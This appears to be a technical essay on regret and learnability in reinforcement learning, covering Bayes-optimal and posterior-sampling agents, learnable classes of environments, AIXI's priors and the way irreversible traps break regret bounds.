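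Now suppose the only other arm always gives a reward of 0.6. At γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the unknown arm. If that arm is the good one, the agent loses 0.4 at every step and never finds out. Its Bayesian regret is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, whereas trying the arm once would give a regret of 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.006. Trying the arm is better once the effective horizon exceeds about 150 steps. At γ = 0.9999, Bayesian regret is only 0.00006.

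Economists call the failure at γ = 0.99 incomplete learning. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who chooses from a finite list of prices without knowing the demand at each. Even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the demand fully. Farias and Gutin prove that for every fixed γ, there is a bandit in which the Gittins policy has linear cumulative regret for some values of the arms. The agent stops exploring once its estimates for two arms are far enough apart, and with positive probability it has abandoned the better arm. The policy can still be optimal at that γ because losses many horizons away have almost no weight.

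Farias and Gutin also show that an agent in a bandit problem can avoid linear Bayesian regret by raising its discount factor over time. If the effective horizon doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles, cumulative Bayesian regret over T steps is at most of order (log T)⁴ for suitable priors.

Frank Kelly studied this limit in 1981 for arms that pay 0 or 1 with unknown probabilities. He proved that, under mild conditions on the prior, the optimal policy approaches a "least failures" rule as γ approaches one. Under this rule, the agent pulls the arm with the fewest failures and breaks ties in favour of the arm with more successes. An agent with γ close enough to one would therefore leave an arm with 100 successes and one failure to try an arm it has never pulled.

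Following Kelly's limiting rule forever would be a mistake. Suppose two arms pay out with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. On average, the first fails once every five pulls and the second once every two, so an agent that keeps their failures equal pulls them in a ratio of five to two. It averages 0.714 per step instead of 0.8, and its regret tends to 0.086. The optimal policy for each γ follows the rule only for a while and then settles on the arm that looks best, and it settles later the closer γ is to one. So even in an environment without traps, a metapolicy with vanishing regret can converge at each time step to a fixed policy whose regret does not vanish.

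Chang and Lai (1987), in *Optimal stopping and dynamic allocation*, found simple index rules that are asymptotically optimal for discounted bandits. Their results cover arms whose reward distributions belong to an exponential family, which includes the normal distribution and the 0-or-1 rewards that Kelly studied. They derived the rules from a continuous-time version of the problem of deciding when to give up on an arm. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) credits them with first noticing the link between the Gittins index and upper confidence bounds, which rank arms by the highest average reward each could plausibly have.

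The note proves a simple version of this link for normally distributed rewards. As γ approaches one, the Gittins index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's beliefs about the arm's average reward, which is the value that the agent believes the average is below with probability γ. This is about 2.3 standard deviations above the agent's estimate at γ = 0.99 and 3.7 at γ = 0.9999. The match holds only when γ is close to one. At shorter horizons, upper confidence bounds can lead to wasteful exploration when rewards are noisy, because they don't account for how long it takes to learn from those rewards.

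The proof compares the agent with two simpler ones. An agent that learns an arm's true average after one pull must value the arm at least as highly as the original agent does, which gives an upper bound on the index. The lower bound comes from an agent that samples the arm for a set number of steps and then either keeps it forever or gives it up. The number of steps grows slowly as γ approaches one, so the agent learns the average almost exactly while the share of value lost to sampling shrinks to zero. The two bounds therefore meet in the limit. This works because an agent that gives up a bad arm has lost only the time it spent on it. If sampling could also destroy the alternatives, the loss might not shrink as the horizon grows.

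## When a class of environments can be learned

No agent can have low regret in both environments with the actions swapped, though each is easy on its own. Whether regret can go to zero therefore depends on the whole set of environments the agent might face.

### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy's 2017 essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise. Take a set H of environments and a metapolicy, and let π_γ be its policy for discount factor γ. The metapolicy learns H if, for every environment μ in H,

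V*(μ) − V(π_γ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1.

H is a learnable class if some metapolicy learns it.

Here, "learn" refers only to regret, so the agent need not find out which environment it is in. If a thousand environments differ only in rooms that no good policy enters, a metapolicy can learn the whole class without telling any of them apart.

A class with only one environment is always learnable. For each γ, the metapolicy can use the best policy for that environment, so its regret is zero. This holds even if the environment has traps, because the best policy avoids them. A larger class with traps can also be learnable. If b were the trap action in both of Kosoy's environments, the agent could always take a. When the trap is a in one environment and b in the other, the class is unlearnable, but it becomes learnable if the agent can first "inspect" the actions safely.

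The union of two learnable classes can be unlearnable, as with the two swapped environments, so there is no largest learnable class to use as a default. Any learnable class must exclude at least one of these two environments, and the definition gives no reason to exclude one rather than the other.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines "learnable" differently. It calls a class of problems learnable if some fixed policy guarantees sublinear cumulative regret. Even a single known environment can be unlearnable in this sense. The charging machine is an example, because every fixed policy has linear regret there.

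A fixed discount factor can also lead to linear regret by making the agent short-sighted. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 must choose between a reward of 1 per step for ten steps, then nothing, and a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The first option has a normalised value of 0.65, so the agent takes it, and after those ten steps its cumulative regret grows by 0.5 per step. Kosoy's definition avoids this problem because the metapolicy chooses the steady 0.5 at every γ above 0.933.

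Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, deals with such cases by restricting the environments. An environment is recoverable if following even the worst policy for the first t steps reduces the value still achievable afterwards by an amount that goes to zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment, a policy that becomes optimal in the long run has sublinear regret, under mild conditions on the discounting. But recoverability is very demanding when γ is constant, because the agent must be able to make up for a late mistake within the same short horizon as an early one. The thesis therefore recommends discount weights that make the horizon grow over time. Kosoy's definition lengthens the horizon by raising γ instead.

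### Bayes-optimal agents and learnable classes

Proposition 1 of the 2017 essay connects learnability, whose definition does not mention a prior, to Bayes-optimality. Suppose H is learnable and countable (its members can be listed as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on), and a prior gives every member a positive weight. Then the Bayes-optimal metapolicy, which uses the Bayes-optimal policy for each γ, learns H.

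The proof starts from any metapolicy π that learns H and shows that its Bayesian regret goes to zero. Because the weights sum to one, for any ε > 0 some finite set of environments has all but at most ε of the weight. The remaining environments add at most ε to Bayesian regret, because regret is never above 1. In each environment of the finite set, the regret of π is below ε once γ is above some threshold. Since there are finitely many thresholds, the regret is below ε in the whole set once γ is above the highest one. Bayesian regret is then at most 2ε, and since ε can be as small as we like, it goes to zero.

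The Bayes-optimal metapolicy, π*, has the lowest possible Bayesian regret at every γ. Its Bayesian regret is at most that of π, so it goes to zero too.

It remains to get from the average to the individual environments. Regret is never negative, because no policy does better in an environment than the best policy for it. A single term of the average therefore cannot be larger than the whole average:

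w(μ) [V*(μ) − V(π*, μ)] ≤ BR(π*).

Dividing by the prior weight gives

regret of π* in μ ≤ BR(π*) / w(μ).

As γ approaches one, BR(π*) goes to zero while the weight w(μ) stays the same, so the regret of π* goes to zero in every environment of the class. This completes the proof.

For the bandit with an untried arm that is good with probability 0.01, this bound is exact at one discount factor and loose at another. At γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the arm, so its regret in the environment where the arm is good is 0.4, which equals the bound of 0.004/0.01. At γ = 0.9999, the bound for the same environment is 0.006, but the agent's regret there is zero because it finds the good arm on its first pull. All the Bayesian regret then comes from the environment where the arm is bad.

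The last step of the proof works for any metapolicy. If a metapolicy's Bayesian regret goes to zero, so does its regret in every environment with positive weight. For a countable class whose members all have positive weight, it is therefore equivalent to say that the class is learnable and that the minimum Bayesian regret goes to zero. Changing the weights can make learning faster or slower, but as long as they all stay positive and do not depend on γ, it cannot change whether the criterion is met. (How little the bound guarantees for environments with tiny weights is a separate matter.)

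The essay calls Proposition 1 a "frequentist" justification for Bayesian agents. A frequentist guarantee holds in each environment separately, whatever its probability. Someone who rejects priors might look for a metapolicy with such a guarantee. The proposition shows that if such a metapolicy exists for a countable class, a Bayes-optimal agent with any positive prior has the guarantee too.

The agent does not have to be exactly Bayes-optimal. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves in its appendix that the same conclusion holds for any metapolicy whose expected value under the prior gets arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal value as γ approaches one. This matters because computing the exact Bayes-optimal policy can be infeasible even for a few small MDPs.

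### Hutter's earlier theorem

Much of this argument appeared earlier in Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, which proved a similar theorem for undiscounted rewards. A policy is self-optimizing for a class if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. Hutter showed that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing if and only if some policy is.

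The policies in the theorem depend on the agent's lifespan m, so they are in effect metapolicies. The proof divides by the prior weight in the same way and also gives a rate. If some sequence of policies loses at most Δ(m) in total reward in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy for lifespan m loses at most Δ(m)/w(μ) in environment μ.

Hutter applied this to ergodic MDPs, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. These contain no traps, because a policy that entered one could not return to the states outside it. A simple policy for them acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. With a lifespan of a million steps, it explores for about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the total. Its estimates then have errors of order 1/√10,000, which is also 1 per cent. The loss per step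 shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3), so a lifespan a thousand times longer reduces it by a factor of ten. By the theorem, the Bayes-optimal policy also learns any countable class of ergodic MDPs. The m^(−1/3) rate also holds for the Bayes-optimal policy only if the class is finite, because the constant multiplying m^(−1/3) may have no upper bound across an infinite class.

Hutter considered the dependence on m a weakness and proved another version for a single policy that runs forever, concerning its discounted future value at later and later times. The bound then contains the posterior weight of the true environment instead of its prior weight, so the proof must also show that, with probability one, this posterior weight does not shrink to zero. This holds because the true environment keeps predicting the observations at least about as well as the mixture does.

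This version is harder to apply because the comparison policies must do well from whatever situation the Bayes-optimal agent has reached, and that agent may not have explored much. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the theorem as a source of great confusion, because the original statement did not make clear which policy generates the history. For ergodic MDPs, Hutter met the condition with discount weights such as 1/k² at step k, which make the effective horizon grow over time. Discounting with a constant γ does not work, because the horizon never becomes long enough for the loss from exploring afresh to be negligible.

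### What countability contributes

By Proposition 2 of the 2017 essay, a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. This makes it easier to show that a class is learnable.

For the proof, let the environments be μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. For each k, some metapolicy learns the first k environments. Its regret in all of them is below 1/k once γ is above some threshold γ_k, and one can choose these thresholds to increase towards one. The combined metapolicy uses the kth of these metapolicies whenever γ lies between γ_k and γ_(k+1). As γ approaches one, k grows without bound, so any given environment is eventually among the first k, and the regret there is below 1/k, which goes to zero.

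Every unlearnable countable class therefore contains a finite unlearnable subset. This subset may need more than two members. Suppose a panel has three buttons, two leading to heaven and one to hell, with one environment for each position of the button that leads to hell. Any two of these environments form a learnable class, because the agent can press the button that is safe in both. All three together are unlearnable, because the agent must press at least one of the buttons first with probability 1/3 or more, and that button leads to hell in one of the environments.

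Proposition 2 fails for uncountable classes, even without traps. Consider a game in which the agent guesses the next bit of an infinite sequence, receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and then sees the bit. Each possible sequence defines one environment. Any finite set of N sequences is learnable, because the agent can follow one sequence until it gives a wrong guess and then switch to another, making at most N−1 mistakes. But the class of all sequences is unlearnable. If fair coin tosses generate the sequence, every policy earns 1/2 per step on average, while the optimal policy for that sequence earns 1. Average regret is therefore 1/2 at every discount factor, but it would go to zero if a metapolicy's regret went to zero for every sequence.

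The class of all computable sequences, by contrast, is countable, because each sequence has a program and all programs can be listed. It is therefore learnable, and in this game a much stronger result than Proposition 1 holds. The Bayes-optimal agent guesses whichever next bit has the greater total weight among the remaining sequences, so every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true sequence is never eliminated, so an agent that gives it an initial weight of w makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. For a weight of 0.001, that is at most nine mistakes.

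The proof of Proposition 1 uses countability twice. First, its final step divides by the environments' weights, so these must be positive, and only countably many positive weights can sum to one. Second, it needs a finite set of environments that carries almost all the weight, so that there is a highest threshold for γ. Under a continuous prior, each environment has a weight of zero, so the bound implies nothing about any particular one. Hutter suggests restricting the prior to MDPs with rational or computable transition probabilities, which are countable and come arbitrarily close to all the others. He adds that most of his results also hold in some form for continuous families, under mild smoothness conditions.

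### All computable environments

The set of all computable environments is countable too, but it is not learnable, because it contains the two environments with swapped actions.

This matters for AIXI, whose "universal" prior over these environments gives more weight to simpler ones. In Hutter's version, an environment's weight is proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

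AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, but its Bayesian regret does not go to zero. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the two swapped environments. Any policy's regrets in these two environments add up to at least 1, so its Bayesian regret is at least the smaller of w₁ and w₂, for every discount factor. If both weights are 2⁻³⁰, this lower bound is about one in a billion. Proposition 1 still does not apply, because it requires Bayesian regret to go to zero, so it gives AIXI no guarantee in any environment.

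A trap in one environment can also cause regret in another environment that has no traps. Suppose action a always gives a reward of 0.5. In one environment, action b gives 1 and does no harm, and in the other it leads to hell. An agent that gives the harmless environment a weight of 0.1 expects 0.5 from always taking a, and at most 0.1 from trying b, so it never tries b, however close γ is to one. If b is harmless, the agent's regret is 0.5 at every horizon. Kosoy calls this failure "Bayesian paranoia".

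*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme example. A "dogmatic" prior gives a very high weight to an environment in which any departure from some chosen policy leads to hell. AIXI then follows that policy as long as the policy's expected rewards stay above some small level. If the chosen policy got only every third bit right in the game of guessing bits, AIXI would average 1/3 per step, which is worse than tossing a coin.

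A Bayes-optimal agent whose prior contained only computable sequences would soon guess almost every bit correctly in the same game. Both this prior and AIXI's can give the true environment a positive weight, but AIXI does worse because its prior also contains environments in which a different guess would be fatal, and it cannot rule these out without making that guess.

The universal prior also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, roughly the programming language used to describe environments. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), this choice is fairly harmless in pure prediction, where it changes the number of errors only by a constant. For AIXI, an unlucky choice can produce a dogmatic prior. Hutter had expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but Leike concludes that, until someone finds new arguments for its optimality, AIXI is a theory of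 intelligence only relative to a prior.

Laurent Orseau proved a related negative result for fixed γ as time goes to infinity. If a class contains all computable deterministic environments, then for any Bayes-optimal policy there is an environment where the policy's value stays 1/2 below optimal from some point on. The agent eventually judges its current strategy good enough and stops testing the alternative, so it never finds out if the alternative later becomes much better.

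Getting a guarantee from Proposition 1 therefore requires either removing environments until the class is learnable or changing what the agent can do, for example by letting it delegate actions to an advisor.

### Learnable but slow

A class of environments can be learnable but infeasible to learn in practice. The password game, for example, has one environment for each of the 2ⁿ passwords of n bits. This class is learnable because the agent can try every password and a wrong attempt takes only n steps, but the agent may need up to 2ⁿ attempts.

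But each failure rules out only one password, so even the best policy needs up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about half as many on average if all passwords are equally likely. The table shows the average number of steps this takes and the effective horizon at which Bayesian regret falls to 0.1.

| Length of the password | Average steps to find it | Effective horizon for a Bayesian regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
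| 10 bits | about 5,000 | about 48,000 |
| 20 bits | about 10 million | about 98 million |
| 40 bits | about 22 trillion | about 205 trillion |

At a thousand steps per second, an agent would need about 700 years on average to find a 40-bit password. Yet the environment is simple by the usual measures, since a short set of rules plus 40 bits describes it, and an agent that knows the password reaches the reward in 40 steps. So no general regret bound can grow only polynomially with both the length of an environment's description and the time it takes to get around in it.

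The bound from Proposition 1 is much too pessimistic here. With 20 bits and equal weights, each password has a weight of about one in a million, so the bound allows the regret in a single environment to be about a million times the Bayesian regret. At long horizons, the actual regret for the last password on the agent's list is only about twice the Bayesian regret.

Now let the class contain passwords of every finite length. The class is still countable, and every finite subset is learnable, so the whole class is learnable by Proposition 2. But for any discount factor and any metapolicy, some passwords are so long that the agent will almost certainly not find them within its effective horizon, and its regret in those environments is close to 1.

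## Posterior-sampling bounds and how they exclude traps

Proposition 1 guarantees that a Bayes-optimal agent learns any learnable countable class, but it gives no rate, and computing the Bayes-optimal policy can be infeasible. Posterior sampling requires less computation and has explicit bounds on its Bayesian regret. The proofs of these bounds require a limit on the loss from a single mistake. Without such a limit, posterior sampling can do far worse than the Bayes-optimal policy.

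### The algorithm

The agent starts with a prior over MDPs and acts in episodes. At the start of each episode, it draws one MDP from its current posterior, computes the optimal policy for that MDP and follows it until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior on what it has observed.

William Thompson proposed posterior sampling in 1933, and Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000 under the name "Bayesian dynamic programming". Osband, Van Roy and Russo proved the first regret bound for it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013). They point out that the agent chooses each policy with the probability that it is optimal. For example, if an agent assigns probability 0.7 to one arm of a bandit being the best, it pulls that arm 70 per cent of the time. As evidence accumulates, the sampled environments come to resemble the true one and the agent gradually stops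 exploring.

Most earlier algorithms with guarantees relied on optimism, treating each unfamiliar action as being as good as the data allow. This usually means searching a whole family of plausible environments, whereas posterior sampling draws one MDP per episode, solves it, and acts as if it were the true one until the episode ends. A Bayes-optimal agent has a still harder task, because it plans for what it will learn later. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) explains that later authors dropped Strens's name for posterior sampling to distinguish it from Bayes-optimal planning.

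### From regret to prediction error

Let M* be the true MDP, M_k the MDP the agent draws in episode k, and π_k the optimal policy for M_k. Let V(π, M) be the expected total reward of policy π over one episode in M, and V*(M) the maximum of V(π, M) over all policies π. The regret in episode k is V*(M*) − V(π_k, M*).

This is hard to analyse directly because the agent never observes the optimal policy for M*. But given the history so far, M* and M_k have the same distribution, since the posterior is the distribution of M* given the history and M_k is a draw from it. Therefore V*(M*) and V*(M_k) have the same expectation. Since π_k is optimal for M_k, V*(M_k) equals V(π_k, M_k), and so

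E[V*(M*) − V(π_k, M*)] = E[V(π_k, M_k) − V(π_k, M*)].

The right-hand side involves only one policy, π_k, and equals the reward the drawn model predicts for it minus the reward it actually earns.

For example, suppose each episode is a single pull of a two-armed bandit. The first arm gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives a reward of 1 with prior probability 0.3 and otherwise gives 0. The first episode has four cases.

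| Second arm in reality | Second arm in the draw | Probability | Regret | Predicted minus actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 | Pays 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays 1 | Pays 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pays 0 | Pays 1 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pays 0 | Pays 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 0.21, but they differ from row to row. An agent that overlooks a good arm loses 0.5 with no prediction error, and in the opposite case the prediction error is twice the loss. The equality therefore holds for regret averaged over the prior, but not in each environment.

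The proof then splits the prediction error across the steps of the episode. At each step, the drawn model may be wrong about the immediate reward or about the probabilities of the next state. The total error is the expected sum of these one-step errors along the path the agent takes in the true environment, so errors about states the agent never visits don't count. An error in the next-state probabilities counts for more if the possible next states differ greatly in value.

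The rest of the proof mostly adds up estimation errors. After N tries of an action in a state, the error in its estimated probabilities is of order 1/√N. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n, so a hundred times as many tries produce only about ten times the total error. Cumulative regret therefore grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

Traps interfere with this argument in two ways. First, each error is multiplied by the difference in value between two next states, and if one of those states is a trap, that difference grows with the horizon. Second, the agent has to return to a state to benefit from what it learned there, and it can't return once it has entered a trap.

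### Bounds with resets

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes. Osband and colleagues proved that, for any prior, the cumulative Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most of order S√(AH³K), up to logarithmic factors. Later proofs reduced the factor S to √S, but only for restricted priors, such as those in which the agent's beliefs about different states are independent.

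Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed this restriction. They proved that unmodified posterior sampling has a cumulative Bayesian regret of order

√(SAH³K)

under every prior, again up to logarithms. Their environments may follow different rules at different steps of an episode. For such environments, no algorithm has a better rate under the worst prior. (If the rules stay the same throughout the episode, the best possible rate is lower by a factor of √H, which the theorem does not reach.)

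The drawn model supplies both the transition probabilities and the values that weight their errors, so the errors could line up with the values. One earlier approach handled this by allowing for every possible alignment, which added the extra factor of √S. Goo and Hong instead compare both the drawn and the true model with the agent's observed frequencies, so they can measure each model's deviation against that model's own values. Only one term, which involves the difference between the two sets of values, still needs the earlier treatment, and they show that it does not affect the main rate.

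With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and a million episodes, the bound is √(10 × 4 × 8,000 × 1,000,000), or about 566,000 units of reward, leaving out constants and logarithms. An episode yields at most 20 units, so the bound permits about 28,000 episodes, or 2.8 per cent of the total, in which the agent earns nothing. With 100 million episodes, it permits about 283,000 such episodes, although their share of the total falls to 0.28 per cent.

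Actual regret can be far below the bound. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) applies posterior sampling to a simulated online retailer and evaluates a related bound at about 660,000 over 500 sales seasons. The agent's regret in the simulations averaged 109.

For a small number of episodes, the regret bound exceeds the total reward available, so it rules nothing out. This applies to an agent with one life, which has only one episode. In the example with 10 states, the formula gives 566 units for a single episode, in which the agent could earn at most 20. The bound falls below the total available reward only after SAH = 800 episodes. Goo and Hong's full bound also has a second term of order S²AH², here 160,000 units, which raises the threshold to about 11,000 episodes.

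Resets limit the damage from a mistake. Every episode begins in a starting state that does not depend on the agent's earlier actions, so an agent that falls into a trap loses at most the reward available in the rest of that episode. In the proof, the values of any two next states differ by at most H. An agent can therefore fall into traps in thousands of episodes and still satisfy the theorem's regret bound.

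These bounds all hold on average over the prior, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that posterior sampling may still learn slowly in some hard environments. If a single environment has positive prior weight, dividing the bound by that weight gives a bound for that environment, as in Proposition 1. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet proved a worst-case bound for the unmodified algorithm.

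### Continuing environments

Without resets, the agent has no natural moment to draw a new sample from its posterior, so the designer has to divide its life into artificial episodes. The algorithm in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues, 2017) ends an episode when it becomes longer than the previous one, or when the number of times the agent has tried some action in some state has doubled. This rule requires the agent to count visits to every state, which is impractical in large environments.

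*Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) gives a simpler rule. At each step, with probability 1−γ, the agent samples a new environment from its posterior and adopts a policy that is optimal for that environment at discount factor γ. Otherwise, it keeps its current policy. The average time between samples is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is also the effective horizon.

In this work, γ is only a design parameter. The designer cares about the undiscounted total over T steps, and regret is T times the best long-run average reward minus the reward the agent collects. Xu and colleagues set γ = 1 − √(SA/T) and prove that the cumulative Bayesian regret is then of order

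τS√(AT),

up to logarithms. The symbol τ stands for the reward averaging time. It bounds how far the optimal policy's expected total reward over any number of steps, from any starting state, can be from that number times its long-run average. If the agent may start 30 unrewarded steps away from a place that pays 1 per step forever, τ is at least 30.

With 10 states and 4 actions, the formula for γ gives an effective horizon of about 158 steps when T is a million and 1,580 steps when T is 100 million. So γ approaches one as T grows, but the agent plans over a shrinking fraction of T. This shorter horizon is enough because in these environments no mistake loses more than a fixed amount of reward if the agent acts optimally afterwards. When T is a million, the bound is about 20,000τ and the total reward is at most a million, so the bound is informative only if τ is below 50.

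The theorem assumes that every environment in the prior is weakly communicating. In such an environment, the agent can get from any state to any other within some set of states, and it eventually leaves all other states for good, whatever it does. The best long-run average reward is then the same from every state, so no action can lower it and no action is a trap. In the first of Kosoy's environments with swapped actions, the assumption fails because the agent can stay in the good state forever but can't return to it from the bad one. Xu and colleagues call weakly communicating environments the most general class for which finite-time regret bounds are plausible.

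The assumption also requires a single τ for the whole prior. A prior that includes environments with recovery times of 10, 100, 1,000 steps and so on without bound does not qualify, even though none of these environments contains a trap.

When the assumption holds, posterior sampling's regret per step is at most of order τS√(A/T), which goes to zero as T grows. Posterior sampling therefore has vanishing Bayesian regret, with the T steps weighted equally instead of discounted. The same is true of the Bayes-optimal policy for T steps.

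Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, proved a worst-case regret bound for a modified algorithm that draws many models and combines them optimistically. With S states, A actions and T time steps, the bound is of order D√(SAT) for sufficiently large T, where the diameter D is the expected time to travel between the two states hardest to connect. A trap with no way out makes D infinite. They describe a finite diameter as necessary for interesting regret bounds in this setting.

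More recent work on continuing environments has changed the setting more than the rate. *Informed Posterior Sampling* (2023) gives the agent recorded demonstrations to start from and takes the episode length as an input. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) does allow regions that the agent can't leave, but its methods require advance knowledge of which states can follow each action in each state. In the swapped-actions example, that knowledge would identify which of the two environments the agent is in.

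### Regret measured from the states actually reached

Another group of results allows traps but leaves most of the loss they cause out of the regret. In *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Liu and Su (2020) study agents that run without a restart and therefore, as they put it, without reliable recovery. They define regret as the sum, over T steps, of the difference between the best normalised value obtainable from the agent's current state and the reward it receives.

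Like the measure Hutter considered for heaven and hell, this one counts a fatal first move only once. In the swapped-actions example, the difference is 1 at the fatal step and 0 at every later step, so the total is 1 however long the agent runs. An agent that pulls the wrong bandit arm once and then switches to an arm that always gives a reward of 1 also has a total of 1.

He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, sum a similar difference, the best discounted value from each visited state minus the value of the agent's policy from there. The step into the trap then adds the whole discounted loss to the regret, 1/(1−γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, but all later steps still add nothing. Their algorithm, which uses optimism instead of posterior sampling, has a regret of order √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially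 better in the worst case. They acknowledge that an agent may get stuck in bad states after its first few steps, so their guarantee does not ensure that it learns a good policy. They consider this a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs.

These bounds would not establish the criterion even in environments without traps. In normalised units, the bound of He and colleagues is of order √(SAT/(1−γ)). With 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, it falls below T, the largest possible total regret, only after 4,000 steps. By then 40 effective horizons have passed, and the remaining rewards have practically no weight in the agent's normalised value measured from the start.

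In *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024) divide an agent's total shortfall at a given time into the reward it has already lost, the loss from having reached a worse state, and the "residual regret" from acting suboptimally from then on. For the agent that took the fatal action, these are 0.01, 0.99 and 0 after one step at γ = 0.99, in normalised units. Adelman and colleagues study the residual regret because it is the only part the agent can still control. This makes sense for an agent deciding what to do next, but it leaves out the 0.99 lost by reaching a worse state.

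The expected residual regret of posterior sampling provably shrinks exponentially fast when there are finitely many candidate environments. The theorem's conditions also rule out traps, which are regions that the agent can enter but never leave, so the theorem doesn't cover the example with a trap.

### A trap that the agent keeps risking

Suppose action a always gives a reward of 0.99. In one environment, which has a prior weight of 0.95, action b is fatal and the agent receives no reward from then on. In the other, which has a weight of 0.05, b is safe and always gives a reward of 1. Action a gives the same reward in both environments, so the agent learns nothing about b by taking it.

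The Bayes-optimal policy is to take a forever, which earns 0.99 per step. Trying b at the start has an expected normalised value of at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, and delaying the attempt doesn't make it worthwhile. In the harmless environment, the agent earns 0.01 less per step than the optimum, so its Bayesian regret is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 at every discount factor.

A posterior-sampling agent draws the harmless environment with probability 0.05, and it then takes b. Otherwise it takes a, learns nothing, and faces the same 0.05 chance at the next draw. The probability that it has tried b after n draws is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at draw 14 and 90 per cent at draw 45. Since b is fatal with probability 0.95, the agent has destroyed itself by draw 45 with probability 0.86.

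If the posterior-sampling agent makes a new draw at every step, its Bayesian regret is about 0.79 at γ = 0.99 and 0.94 at γ = 0.9999. Regret rises with the horizon because the agent has time for more draws. Drawing less often reduces regret, but not enough: with the rule of Xu and colleagues, which averages one redraw per effective horizon, regret approaches about 0.09 as γ approaches one, still 180 times the Bayes-optimal level. Their agent is also meant to run for many effective horizons. With two states, two actions and a lifetime of a million steps, their formula sets γ to 0.998, and the agent survives for about 10,000 steps on average in the fatal environment.

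The equality between regret and prediction error still holds at each draw. With probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, b is fatal but the agent draws the harmless environment. The model then predicts a reward of 1 per step where the agent will get 0. As with the swapped actions, the agent corrects the error too late, and until then no amount of experience with a makes the error less likely.

Posterior sampling goes wrong because it chooses actions according to how likely they are to be optimal, regardless of how much the agent could gain or lose. It would try b just as often if b's possible advantage over a were 0.000001 instead of 0.01.

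The same behaviour is judged differently when the environment resets. Suppose the agent returns to the start after every 20 steps and has a million episodes. It tries b after about 20 draws on average, loses at most one episode, and knows the right action from then on, so its cumulative Bayesian regret is about 19 units of reward. Trying b is now also Bayes-optimal, because the expected gain is about 10,000 units (a 5 per cent chance of an extra 0.2 in each of a million episodes) and the expected loss is at most 19.

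*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) gives a general formula for survival without resets. If the agent's chance of entering an irreversible state at step t is ε_t, its probability of surviving is the product of the factors 1−ε_t. This product goes to zero if the risk is constant, but it can stay positive if the risk shrinks quickly enough. For example, if the nth draw carried a risk of 0.05/n², the agent would survive forever with probability 0.92. The paper's conclusion is therefore too strong when it says that agents without resets inevitably end up in an irreversible state unless they can avoid such hazards completely. For the risk to shrink in this way, however, the agent would need some safe source of evidence about b.

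Even when such a source exists, posterior sampling may not use it. In the swapped-actions example with the extra action "inspect", the class is learnable because a suitable metapolicy has vanishing regret. But inspecting earns nothing, so no policy that is optimal for a known environment ever inspects. A posterior-sampling agent follows only such policies, so it guesses at the first step and has a regret of 1/2 in both environments at every discount factor.

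Boone and colleagues discuss a milder form of this problem, in which the optimal policy for the sampled environment gathers information slowly. In their variant, the sample determines only when the agent explores, and a separate policy, fixed in advance, determines how it explores. Their theorem requires this exploration policy to have some chance of trying every action, including any fatal actions, in every state it can reach, so the theorem also relies on a reset after each episode. Kosoy's algorithm for environments with traps keeps posterior sampling but lets the agent delegate actions to an advisor.

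## Fatal environments that the average hides

A Bayes-optimal agent avoids an action that is probably fatal but takes one that is fatal with a small enough probability. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely environments. Action a gives a reward of 0.99 per step in all of them. Action b gives 1 per step in 999 of them, but in the remaining one it destroys the agent, which then receives nothing.

| Policy | Regret in each harmless environment | Regret in the fatal environment | Bayesian regret |
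|---|---|---|---|
| Always take a | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00999 |
| Always take b | 0 | 0.99 | 0.00099 |

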